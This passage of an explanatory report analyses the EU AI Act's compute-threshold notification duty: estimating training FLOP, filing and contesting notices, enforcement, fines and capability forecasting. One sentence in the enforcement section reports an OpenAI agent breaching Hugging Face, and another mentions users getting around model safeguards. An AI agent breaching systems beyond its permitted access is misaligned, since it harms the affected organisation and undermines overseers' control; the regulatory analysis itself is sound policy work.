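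The table assumes the company fixes the number of training days. Many developers instead fix the number of tokens, so an efficient cluster finishes early and total compute hardly changes. A forecast based on a fixed data plan is therefore more reliable than one based on booked chip time.

### The 30% margin

The European Commission allows a 30% margin of error around the reported estimate, whatever estimation method a provider chooses. It does so because precise figures can be hard to get, particularly before training is complete. The Commission expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainty.

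If the estimate is E, the true value therefore lies between 0.7E and 1.3E. The upper end reaches 10^25 when E is about 7.7 × 10^24, and the lower end reaches it when E is about 1.4 × 10^25. Between those two figures, an acceptable estimate is not accurate enough to show whether the model will reach the threshold.

The 30% margin does not change the threshold, so a company that estimates 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP can't subtract 30% to avoid notifying the regulator. Estimates between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP are more difficult, because they are below the threshold but adding 30% would bring them to or above it.

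How concerned a provider in this band should be depends on where its estimate falls. As a rough illustration, suppose the true value is equally likely to be anywhere within 30% of the estimate. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 then has about a one in twelve chance of being over the threshold. At 9.2 × 10^24, the figure for pre-training alone in the example above, the chance is more than one in three. Real errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly, but a provider with the higher estimate would struggle to explain why crossing the threshold was not reasonably likely, so early notice seems the better choice. A provider with the lower estimate can more easily justify waiting.

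A provider that waits to notify should try to narrow its estimate. It can run a short test on the actual cluster to replace a guessed utilisation with a measured one, and use token counts as a second way to estimate compute. It can then set an internal alarm for when compute used plus compute approved reaches, for example, 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so that someone has to review the forecast before anyone approves more training. A company that wants to stay below the threshold can also cap the run's compute and record the cap.

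The margin looks reasonable for a developer that has measured its own systems. Chen and colleagues give a utilisation rate and spread for each stage: 85% plus or minus 1.2 points for the first stage, 35% plus or minus 16.5 points for the first round of reinforcement learning, and 56% plus or minus 19 points for the second. If every stage missed by its full spread in the same direction, the total would be off by only about 17%. Without measurements, the error can be far larger. They say that conservatively assuming 30% utilisation throughout would have made their total 2.2 times smaller.

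### Post-training takes a larger share

Pre-training still accounts for the vast majority of training compute for some models, as the AI Office assumed in its April 2025 draft. Ciarfaglia and colleagues spent about 4,000 of roughly 250,000 chip hours on post-training, or less than 1% of the FLOP. However, they did not use large-scale reinforcement learning, and developers who do report that post-training takes a larger share.

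*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) covers the full development of a family of language models. Reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million chip hours, or 17% of all compute apart from offline data generation. The researchers expect this share to grow, because models that reason at length or take many steps with tools produce much longer attempts for each thing they learn. They also say the resources used in post-training are under-reported, so outsiders have little information about them for the largest commercial models.

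However, the number of FLOP performed per chip hour varies between stages of training. In that project, generating attempts took more chip hours than any other part of reinforcement learning, even though generating a token takes only a third as much arithmetic as training on it. The chips must have been running well below their peak for much of that time. If reinforcement learning ran at half the utilisation of the other stages, its 17% of the chip hours would be only about 9% of the FLOP. A provider that applies its pre-training utilisation to every chip hour will therefore overestimate its training compute. Counting tokens is probably the better method for reinforcement learning.

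Experiments with small models suggest that the share of compute used for reinforcement learning should rise with scale. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examined how best to split a fixed compute budget. As the budget grew, the best model size rose from 50 million to 680 million parameters, and the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to about 28%. The largest of these models is still far smaller than anything near the EU threshold, so the trend should not be taken as a forecast for models hundreds of times larger, but it is in the same direction as the chip hours.

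A pre-training estimate alone is a poor guide to a model's total training compute. If post-training takes 20% of the total, a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training reaches 10^25 FLOP. If it takes 28%, 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training is enough. A provider's first estimate therefore needs an allowance for later stages, even if nobody has designed them yet. The obvious basis for that allowance is the provider's last few models.

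### Compute that the training budget doesn't show

The compute used to generate synthetic data is easy to miss because a different team may have generated the data months earlier on different chips. Suppose the company in the worked example has a 100-billion-parameter model write 5 trillion tokens and keeps the best tenth. At two operations per parameter per token, generating them takes 10^24 FLOP. Added to 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, this takes the model past the threshold before post-training begins. If the company counted only the tokens it kept, it would add 10^23 FLOP and stay below the threshold. The European Commission does not explain how to divide this compute when several models train on the same data, so the cautious approach is to add the full amount to each of them.

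Reused weights can have an even larger effect. Suppose a company starts a 5 × 10^24 FLOP run from the weights of an older model that took 6 × 10^24. The budget for the new run shows only 5 × 10^24, but the total is 1.1 × 10^25. If the new model learned from the old one's outputs instead, through distillation, the 6 × 10^24 would not count, and only the compute used to produce the outputs would be added. The two methods can serve much the same purpose, so switching between them partway through a project can create or remove a duty to notify.

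Another problem arises when a provider develops several versions from one large pre-training run, since the Commission treats them all as the same model. For example, a base model might take 7 × 10^24 FLOP, a chat version built on it another 1.5 × 10^24, and a coding version built on the same base another 1.8 × 10^24. Each version is below 9 × 10^24 when counted separately with the base, but the base and both versions total 1.03 × 10^25.

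It is unclear whether the provider has to add the compute for the two branches together. If both versions are one model, the cumulative compute used to train that model includes both branches. But the general rule covers compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and training the coding version did not contribute to the chat version's. Counting the branches separately seems more sensible, since no single set of weights was trained with more than 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A provider that does so should still keep a running total for the whole family, because both branches would certainly count if it later merged them.

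### Modifying somebody else's model

A company that modifies another provider's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission treats exceeding this threshold as an indication that the modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The threshold is relative because training on the same amount of additional data takes more compute for a larger model.

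Modifiers often don't know the original model's training compute, because developers rarely publish it. They should then try to estimate it with the same two formulas. The Commission substitutes a fixed threshold only if they can't. That threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

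Chen and colleagues used 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP to modify Qwen3.5, compared that figure with the 10^25 threshold and concluded that their model was outside the stricter class. This comparison is incomplete for a modifier because the cumulative total includes the compute used to train the original model, and the one-third test requires that figure too.

Qwen3.5's training compute can be roughly estimated from its 17 billion active parameters. If it trained on as many tokens as its predecessor Qwen3, which Ciarfaglia and colleagues put at 36 trillion, the formula gives about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The modification would then be about an eighth of the original, well short of a third, and the combined total of about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP would be below the threshold, so the conclusion probably holds. But if the company could not estimate the original's compute and had to use the fixed line for ordinary models,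 its modification would be about 14 times that line, and the company would become a provider with the basic duties for general-purpose models.

Those basic duties, such as documenting the changes and the new training data, cover only the modification. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier has to notify even if its own work took far less than 10^25 FLOP. For an original trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a modification that uses more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP is enough. The duty starts when the company knows that its modification will pass this threshold, so it has to estimate the compute before it begins the work.

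The final rule is less strict for companies that modify the largest models. The 2025 draft set the threshold for these models at a third of 10^25 floating-point operations, regardless of how much compute the original model had taken to train, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The one-third test also seems to leave a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using 2.5 × 10^24 more. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the second company has used less than a third of the original compute, so it isn't a provider. The first company isn't responsible for changes made by someone else, so neither has to notify. If the second company used 3 × 10^24 instead, it would pass the one-third test and become the provider of a model above 10^25, since the compute used for the original model counts toward the total.

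It isn't always clear who has modified a model. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the weights. The European Commission decides such cases individually, and control over the weights may be an important factor. If the Commission treats the original provider as the modifier, the customers' fine-tuning counts as part of that provider's model, and a provider close to the threshold would need to track it.

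## Filing the EU notice and contesting the classification

The notice to the Commission must contain only one number and an account of how the provider reached it. Most of the work goes into an optional part, where the provider argues that its model does not belong in the stricter class.

### Who files and where

Providers send the notice to the AI Office through EU SEND, a platform that protects the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of submissions. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page that accompanies the formal guidelines, makes the platform compulsory and links to technical instructions. Providers also use EU SEND for serious-incident reports and for the safety frameworks they prepare under the Code of Practice. For notices, the page cites Articles 51(2) and 52(2) but, apparently by mistake, omits Article 52(1), which contains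 the duty to notify.

The provider normally files the notice itself, but an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that acts for a provider based elsewhere, can file instead. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative before they place a model on the EU market, but the notice may be due months earlier. A Californian company planning its first European release may therefore have no representative when the two weeks start. If so, it should file in its own name rather than wait to appoint one.

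The original developer's notice covers only the original model, so a company that becomes a provider by modifying it files its own.

### What the notice contains

Under paragraph 32 of the European Commission's guidelines, the notice should in particular give the compute estimate that triggered the duty, in FLOP to two significant figures. It should also describe how the provider made the estimate, including any approximations it used where it lacked precise information.

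The company in the earlier worked example, which trains on 6,000 H100 chips for 55 days, could meet both requirements in a few lines. It would report 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and state that it used the hardware formula with a peak of 989 × 10^12 operations a second per chip and 40% utilisation. It would list as approximations the 40%, which comes from an earlier run, and the ten days of post-training, which are only planned. It could add that the architecture formula gives the same result for pre-training.

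Reporting an estimate to two significant figures implies more precision than the Commission requires. A figure of 1.1 × 10^25 covers values between 1.05 and 1.15 × 10^25, while the 30% margin of error allows a true value between 0.77 and 1.43 × 10^25. Rounding can also hide that the provider expects to pass the threshold. For example, an estimate of 1.04 × 10^25 rounds to 1.0 × 10^25, which is exactly at the threshold. The provider should notify on the basis of the unrounded estimate and include it in the description.

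A company that modifies a model should report the compute used for its own work and for the original model, because the one-third test compares them. If it had to estimate the original model's compute from public information, it should say so in the same description.

The Commission's two items do not include the planned release date, which is odd for a notice meant to help officials anticipate releases. In its passage on notification, the Commission also does not ask a provider to correct its figure later, for example if utilisation turns out to be 50% and the total reaches 1.4 × 10^25. Sending the date and the correction would take little effort, and the AI Office encourages informal contact during training.

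### Two arguments for an exception

Under Article 52(2), a provider may argue, with its notice, that its model meets the requirement but "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.

This exception is useful for general-purpose models that are less capable than their training compute would suggest. Developers don't need it for narrow models, because they don't have to notify the European Commission of those however much compute they used. The Commission gives models for weather forecasting, chess and speech transcription as examples of narrow models.

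A provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, meaning that it does not match the most advanced models. Since the Act defines systemic risk as specific to those capabilities, showing that the model lacks them is enough. A provider might argue this for a language model with an inefficient design. It might also do so for a large video generator, because the Commission accepts that image and video models typically have a narrower range of abilities than language models.

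Alternatively, a provider can concede that its model is among the most advanced and argue that it still presents no systemic risks. The Commission leaves this possibility open, but its guidelines give no example of an argument that would succeed. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers risks that arise from a model's reach and from reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. One of the most advanced models would very likely create at least one of these risks.

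The provider bears the burden of proof under either argument. Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject the provider's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider has not demonstrated that the model presents no systemic risks. For the argument about capabilities, the Commission will ask whether the evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question.

The word "manifestly" does not appear in Article 52. The Commission seems to have borrowed it from the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, which has a very similar procedure. In 2023 the Commission accepted such arguments for Gmail and Outlook.com but rejected ByteDance's for TikTok, so companies can sometimes meet the standard. A provider could still object that the Commission has set a stricter standard than the AI Act does. It would have less success disputing who bears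 the burden of proof, because that is written in the Act itself.

### Evidence about an unfinished model

A provider that notifies on time may have to describe the capabilities of a model it has not trained yet, so the European Commission accepts predictions. The provider should include whatever it knows at the time about the model's achieved or anticipated capabilities. This can include benchmark results forecast by scaling analyses, which extrapolate from the scores of smaller models.

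Suppose a company trains three small versions of its model with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and they score 31%, 42% and 53% on a difficult benchmark. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 11 points. If the trend continues, the full model, trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would score about 64%. The best available models score 90%, so the company argues that its model will not match them.

Officials would have good reasons to question this forecast, because it extends the trend to a model eleven times larger than any the company has trained and relies on a single benchmark. The largest weakness is probably post-training. If the small models had only pre-training and the full one will also get ten days of reinforcement learning, the small models' scores are weak evidence of how the full model will perform. The company could address these problems by post-training the small models in the same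 proportion, testing them on several benchmarks and giving a range for each forecast.

The Commission strongly advises providers to include other information relevant to the model's capability, such as its architecture, number of parameters and training examples, data curation, training techniques, types of input and output, expected tool use and expected context length (how much material the model can work with at once). Providers don't have to send all this, but they bear the burden of proof, so leaving it out weakens their case. Tool use and context length matter because a model that can use a search engine or read a whole code base may do much better than its unaided benchmark scores suggest.

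A provider that files early faces a harder comparison, because the Commission will judge whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. A company might file in February for a model it will finish in October. If the model is forecast to match February's best model, the company's argument against classification fails, even if several better models come out over the summer. The comparison would be easier if the company learned only in September that the same model would cross the threshold.

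Article 52(2) refers to arguments presented with the notice, but according to the FAQ on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, officials may take into account new information that a provider sends later, once it becomes available. Their decision may also allow for uncertainty in the evidence and set conditions for a future reassessment. Officials don't have to do any of this, so a provider that wants to contest the classification should make its case in the notice, even if that case is provisional, and say when it will have test results.

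### Why planned safeguards do not count

In paragraph 40 of the guidelines, the European Commission says a provider cannot avoid the stricter class by citing mitigations, whether already implemented or only planned. In the Commission's view, a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, and the provider has to keep assessing and reducing them.

The rule makes sense. If a provider could leave the class just by describing its safeguards, it would avoid the testing duties that would reveal whether they worked. Users also find ways around safeguards, and anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove them.

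According to the European Commission's FAQ, a provider may contest the classification if its model would present no systemic risks even without safety and security measures. Training a model to refuse requests about weapons therefore does not support a challenge, because the underlying ability remains.

Filtering the training data is a harder case. A company might remove virology papers so that its model never learns to help with a pathogen. The filter is a safeguard, but it also changes what the model can do, and the Commission lists data curation as useful evidence. The company could fairly present the filter as evidence about the model's capabilities. Its challenge would probably still fail, because a model that lacks one dangerous skill can match the most advanced models in everything else.

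The work on safeguards is not wasted. Providers can use the same measures to meet their duty to mitigate systemic risks under Article 55.

### What follows from each decision

The Commission must give reasons for accepting or rejecting the provider's arguments. Before a rejection, it sends the provider a draft decision and lets it see the file and respond. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines sets a deadline for the decision.

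Filing arguments does not suspend any duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the provider has owed the heavier duties since the model met the condition. If it accepts them, those duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but they still apply to the time before that. The dates below use the same worked example, in which the company files by day 14 and the model passes 10^25 FLOP on day 49.

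| Commission's decision | Heavier duties apply |
|---|---|
| Accepts on day 40 | apparently never, unless the facts change |
| Accepts on day 90 | from day 49 to day 90 |
| Rejects on day 40 | from day 49 |
| Rejects on day 90 | from day 49 |

An early filer faces a harder comparison, but acceptance on day 40 tells it which rules apply before its model crosses the threshold. A provider that waits until day 90 for a decision has to comply in the meantime. If it did not comply because it expected acceptance, and was then refused, it would have to explain 41 days of missed duties.

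After the European Commission accepts a provider's challenge to the classification, it will require the provider to notify it again if any fact behind the decision changes substantially, or if it becomes known that one will. The provider must also notify the Commission again if it learns that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its acceptance, which puts the model in the stricter class.

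If the Commission accepted the forecast of 64% and the finished model scored 88%, the company would have to notify again. It would also have to notify again if it decided to extend reinforcement learning from ten days to forty, because the forecast assumed ten. On the Commission's approach, it would owe that notice when it knew about the extension, before the extra training ended. All versions from one large pre-training run count as the same model, so a release built on an excused base model can reopen the decision even if it has a new name. Even if the facts don't change, the Commission can later designate the model under the separate criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.

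The rules are less clear about a model that falls behind the most advanced ones. Article 52(5) lets a provider ask for reassessment six months after the Commission has designated its model under Article 52(4). It does not mention models that entered the class through the compute threshold. A provider that notified without contesting the classification, and whose model is well behind two years later, therefore has no express procedure for leaving the class. The conditions for reassessment mentioned in the FAQ might help a provider whose arguments the Commission rejected, and the Commission could presumably agree to reassess other cases.

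### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Critics object that training compute measures capability poorly. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German trade press, calls this a structural weakness, because an efficient model below the threshold can develop more dangerous abilities than an inefficient one slightly above it. The inefficient model's provider must notify and then prove its case if it contests the classification, while the efficient model's provider has nothing to file, at least on the Commission's reading of the duty.

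Others object that the threshold, which dates from 2023, is too old. In a Q&A from early 2025, the European Commission wrote that a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk, and it estimated that a training run at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. Bertuzzi called the threshold outdated when he reported that tens of models would soon pass it. As developers get more out of each operation, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today can be far from the best and still fall within the presumption.

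It is hard to say how far above the threshold the leading models are, because their developers have not published official totals. Digital Magazin cites an estimate by RTR, the Austrian regulator, of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3 405B, an open model from Meta. Under the architecture formula, that corresponds to about 15.6 trillion training tokens for a model with 405 billion parameters. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and newer models have probably used much more. As an illustration, running 100,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation would use about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, some thirty times the threshold, though this is not an estimate for any particular model.

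The European Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, although it says this when explaining the lower threshold for general-purpose models. It answers the criticism that the threshold will become outdated by saying that "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level, so the capability that counts as high-impact rises as models improve. When a provider contests its classification, the Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects capability, including benchmark scores. A provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore have a much better chance than one whose model used 3 × 10^26, particularly if competitors were using the larger amount.

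This is a reasonable answer for models above the threshold, but it requires each provider to file, gather evidence and comply while it waits. If tens of models pass the threshold, arguments described as exceptional in the Act could become routine. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would spare many of these providers, but it would also remove the early notice for any efficient model between the two thresholds.

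The reply does nothing about models below the threshold. For those, the Commission relies on its power to designate models using other criteria, and this does not seem to be a priority. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal document had made the designation criteria a lower priority for the year. Some of the groundwork exists, since the Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a pool of experts on how to classify models between September 2024 and June 2025. The six reports described in JRC (2025) include one on compute thresholds and others on frameworks for sorting models into categories.

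Compute is easier to justify as a trigger for the notice than as a measure of risk. Providers can plan their compute use, unlike their benchmark scores, and Article 52(2) then lets them contest the classification with evidence about capability. This justification depends on the Commission deciding quickly and consistently, which outsiders cannot yet check.

### What is public about notices and decisions

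Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk is published and to keep it up to date. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have published one. There also seems to be no public record of how many notices it has received, which models they concern, or whether any provider has contested a classification.

The European Commission says that the AI Office has received information from providers since 2025 and has held technical discussions with them about compliance, and that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice. It does not say how much of that information consisted of notices under Article 52. In its FAQ, the Commission called notification one of the more straightforward duties and said that it expected notices "without any further delay", which suggests that some providers had been slow, although the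 Commission did not say so.

The lack of a published list has a partial legal basis, because Article 52(6) requires the list to respect trade secrets and confidential business information. An entry for a model still in training could reveal a product its developer has not announced. This justifies withholding some entries or delaying them until release, but it is a weak reason to publish no list at all, since many of the listed models would already be on sale.

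Even a complete list of models in the class would not show why a large model was missing. The Commission might have accepted the provider's arguments against classification, the provider might have failed to notify, or the model might have reached the market before August 2025 and had until August 2027 to comply. The Act does not require the Commission to publish its decisions on these arguments alongside the list.

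Providers deciding whether to contest have little basis for judging their chances. They have the word "manifestly" and a list of suggested evidence, but no published decision shows how far behind the best models their models must be. Short summaries of decisions, with the provider's name and technical details removed, would help companies prepare better cases and let outsiders see whether the Commission treats similar models alike.

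## How late or missing notices come to light in the EU

To decide whether a notice was on time, an official compares the day the Commission received it with the day the provider knew, or on the Commission's reading could have foreseen, that its model would pass 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can look up when it received the notice, but the evidence of what the provider knew is in the company's budget minutes, cluster bookings and compute forecasts, which outsiders see only if the company hands them over or an employee leaks them.

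Outsiders may not know about the model either, since the duty can start before training does. Officials have struggled to get access to models, or prompt information about them, even when developers had announced them. Before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, the Commission met with Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview without agreeing on access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. After OpenAI's agent breached Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The AI Office is also small, with 40 people working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

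### Asking the company

The European Commission's most direct way to find out when a provider knew it would reach the threshold is to ask the provider. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the Commission may request the technical documentation that providers have to keep, and any other information it needs to assess whether a provider complies with the Act. A request has to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for wrong answers.

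The technical documentation must record training compute and training time, which is enough to work out roughly when a model passed the threshold, but it may not show when the provider knew that it would. Suppose it shows a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP that lasted 60 days at a steady rate and ended on 30 June. The model passed 10^25 FLOP after 50 days, on 20 June, so a notice received on 1 July would be in time if the two weeks began on 20 June. But the provider may have approved the whole run in February, and the two weeks may have begun then. To find out, officials would have to ask for the approval, the cluster booking and every dated version of the compute forecast. The most useful document is probably the estimate that the Commission's guidelines tell providers to make before the large pre-training run.

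Officials can also demand access to the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission's procedural rules for evaluations and fines, extends this to source code and model weights. Officials could count the parameters from the weights, but not the training tokens, so access alone would not establish how much compute the training took.

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues with companies as the AI Office's preferred first tool, with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The AI Office and a provider could therefore settle a dispute about a late notice without anyone else hearing of it.

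Officials also cannot send a request to a company they don't know about. They could probably ask a known provider whether it is training another model that will pass the threshold, because the answer bears on its compliance with Article 52.

### Experts, customers and employees

The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes a body of 60 independent experts whose tasks include advising on how to classify models. Under Article 90 (ai-act-law.eu), the panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal warning with reasons, if it suspects a model meets the conditions for the stricter class. The Commission may then use its investigative powers. The panel can also ask the Commission to send a request for information.

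At least a simple majority of the members must back an alert, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2025). With 60 members, at least 31 must agree on a written account of the facts. This should filter out rumours, but it is a slow way to catch a missed two-week deadline. Article 90 also refers to a model that meets the conditions, not one that will meet them, so an alert suits a missing notice much better than a late one.

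Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission about its provider. The form described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers infringements of Articles 53 to 55, but not the duty to notify. A complaint could still expose a missing notice. If a customer complains about poor cybersecurity in a model with systemic risk, officials will look for the provider's notice and may find none. The Commission's separate complaint tool for the public covers AI systems, not the models underneath them.

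The whistleblower tool looks more promising for late notices, since people inside the company know the dates. The European Commission describes it as an anonymous channel through which people who work for or with a company that provides or uses AI can report suspected breaches of the Act, if these might harm people's health, their fundamental rights or the public's trust. An engineer may not consider a late filing that serious. Engineers who know the compute forecast also often won't know whether the legal department filed a notice, and they can't check, because the Commission has not published the list of models with systemic risk. An employee who knows both the forecast and whether a notice was filed is likely to be one of a handful of people, so anonymity would give them little protection.

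### Estimates of compute from outside

Outside researchers try to estimate training compute from public information. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, had identified more than 30 models that it believed had passed 10^25 FLOP. When developers publish chip counts, training times or token counts, Epoch can use much the same formulas as the Commission. When they publish nothing, it has to infer compute from reports about clusters or from how well a model performs compared with others.

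Epoch grades its compute estimates by confidence, and even its best grade allows for an error of about a factor of three either way. If Epoch estimates 2 × 10^25, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.7 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25. An estimate must be above about 3 × 10^25 for the whole range to exceed the 10^25 threshold. By contrast, the Commission expects providers' own estimates to be accurate to within 30%.

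The count also doesn't show how many notices providers owed. Companies had announced the models in it by June 2025, so many of their providers have until August 2027 to comply. Some models were probably never for sale in Europe, and several may count as one because they come from the same pre-training run. Other errors lower the count, since outsiders seldom know how much compute went into synthetic data or post-training, and the database leaves out models that nobody has announced.

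Outside estimates of training compute are a reasonable way to check for missing notices on large, released models. If Epoch put a model released in 2026 at 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the AI Office had no notice for it, officials would have good reason to write to the provider. But an estimate made after release can rarely show that a notice came two months late.

### Signs of a late notice

To tell whether a notice is late, an assessor first has to count the days correctly. Under Article 12 of the implementing regulation, time periods in the AI Act begin on the working day after the event. The regulation is mostly about evaluations and fines, but this article refers to time limits under the Act generally. If a company learned on Friday 6 November 2026 that its model would pass the threshold, its two weeks would start on Monday 9 November and end on Monday 23 November, not Friday 20 November. Article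 14 treats a digital document as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement, and as not received if the file is unusable or the Commission can't verify its electronic signature, so a notice uploaded in the last hour could count as late.

Some signs of lateness are visible without the company's internal records.

| Sign | Why it suggests a late notice | What else could explain it |
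|---|---|---|
| The provider releases the model within weeks of notifying | Planning and training usually take longer than that | The company extended training, or decided to sell in the EU, at the last moment |
| The company or its executives gave a compute figure before the notice | Somebody in the company already had the number | The figure was for another model, or for a plan the company dropped |
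| The notice reports measured utilisation for the whole run | Training was over when the company wrote it | The last round of post-training took a model from just below the threshold to just above it |

The gap between notice and release is the easiest of these to check, but its value as evidence depends on the size of the cluster. On the 6,000 chips of the earlier worked example, training takes 49 days to reach the threshold. If a provider files on 1 September and releases the model on 15 September, training must have begun by late July at the latest, and the provider has to explain what it expected then. On 60,000 chips the same training takes five days, so the gap is weaker evidence of when training began. But a company rarely books 60,000 chips on two weeks' notice, and officials could ask when it booked them.

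A public statement about training compute made before the notice is stronger evidence of lateness if it identifies the model and gives the amount. If a chief executive tells investors in March that the company's next model will use 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the notice arrives in June, the company knew the number in March. It could still say that it had no plans at that time to release the model in Europe. A remark about the size of a new data centre is much weaker evidence, because it isn't tied to a particular model.

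None of these signs shows what a company foresaw on a given day, but they give officials a reason to ask for the dated documents. They are of little use to journalists and researchers, who can see when a model came out but not when its provider filed.

### Designation and fines

If the Commission becomes aware of a model with systemic risk without having been notified of it, Article 52(1) allows it to designate the model, that is, place it in the stricter class by decision. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* describes two such cases, one where the model's status was previously unknown and one where the provider failed to notify the Commission.

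Article 52 does not state when the heavier duties begin for a designated model. The better view is that for a model above the compute threshold they apply from the day the model met the condition for classification, as they do when the Commission rejects a provider's arguments against classification. On this view, if a model passed 10^25 FLOP on 1 March and the Commission designated it on 1 October, the provider would have missed seven months of risk assessment, incident reporting and security duties. If the duties began only on designation, a provider would gain by staying silent. When the Commission designates a model below the threshold on other criteria, the provider has a much stronger case that its duties start with the decision.

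A late notice can do far less harm than a missing one. Suppose a company knew in February that its model would pass the threshold, notified the AI Office on 1 June, and the model passed the threshold on 20 June. The AI Office lost more than three months of preparation time, but the company broke only Article 52, because the heavier duties began on 20 June and it missed none of them.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers for late or missing notices. The Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a start-up, €15 million could exceed its whole turnover, but the Commission has to keep fines proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement.

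The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A provider that filed late because it relied on the narrow reading of "becomes known" would presumably deny both. That defence looks weak unless the Court of Justice adopts the narrow reading, because the Court has refused in competition cases to excuse companies that followed mistaken legal advice, and the Commission had published its own reading in advance. Wrong, incomplete or misleading answers to an information request are a separate ground for a fine, so a company that missed a notice could also be fined for giving a false approval date.

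Before fining a provider, the Commission has to send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years to impose a fine. For continuing conduct, the five years start only when the conduct stops, and a failure to notify probably counts as continuing until the provider files. A request for information restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years in total. It is less clear whether the Commission can fine a provider that filed late but before August 2026, when its power to fine began. A provider that still had not filed on 2 August 2026 would find it harder to argue that it cannot be fined.

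In urgent cases the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, so a missing notice alone would not be enough.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. A law-firm note on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that can't be right, because a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, which *IA : après une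 série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (Boursorama, 2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, but the Commission did not name them. A later cash.ch headline, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, names two. Mondaq describes two sets of questions. One went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other covered copyright and training data, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content and had not joined the informal dialogues.

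The reported questions do not include one about notices under Article 52, but the requests themselves do not seem to be public, so such a question may have been asked. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, so the AI Office had already formed a view on who belonged in the class. Notices are the obvious source for that view. A company that received the extra questions without having filed a notice would know that it had to explain why.

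Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies. The Commission does not appear to have announced any fine under Article 101, or any designation for failure to notify, by early December 2026.

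## Forecasting when the next risk tier will be reached

An Article 52 notice reports a model's training compute. Companies that sign the Code of Practice (signatories) also have to forecast capability. Under Measure 1.1 of the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, their safety frameworks must include "estimates of timelines" for when signatories "reasonably foresee that they will have a model that exceeds" the highest risk tier their models have reached so far.

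### What the forecast covers

A signatory must provide one estimate for each systemic risk for which it has defined tiers. Signatories must define tiers for four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. For any other systemic risk, a signatory may use different criteria if tiers don't suit the risk, and then it doesn't have to provide an estimate.

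The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do. At least one must be above any the model has reached, so there is always a next tier to forecast. The word "exceeds" is slightly ambiguous, because it could cover a model that improves a little within its current tier, but the sensible reading is that the forecast concerns the next tier up.

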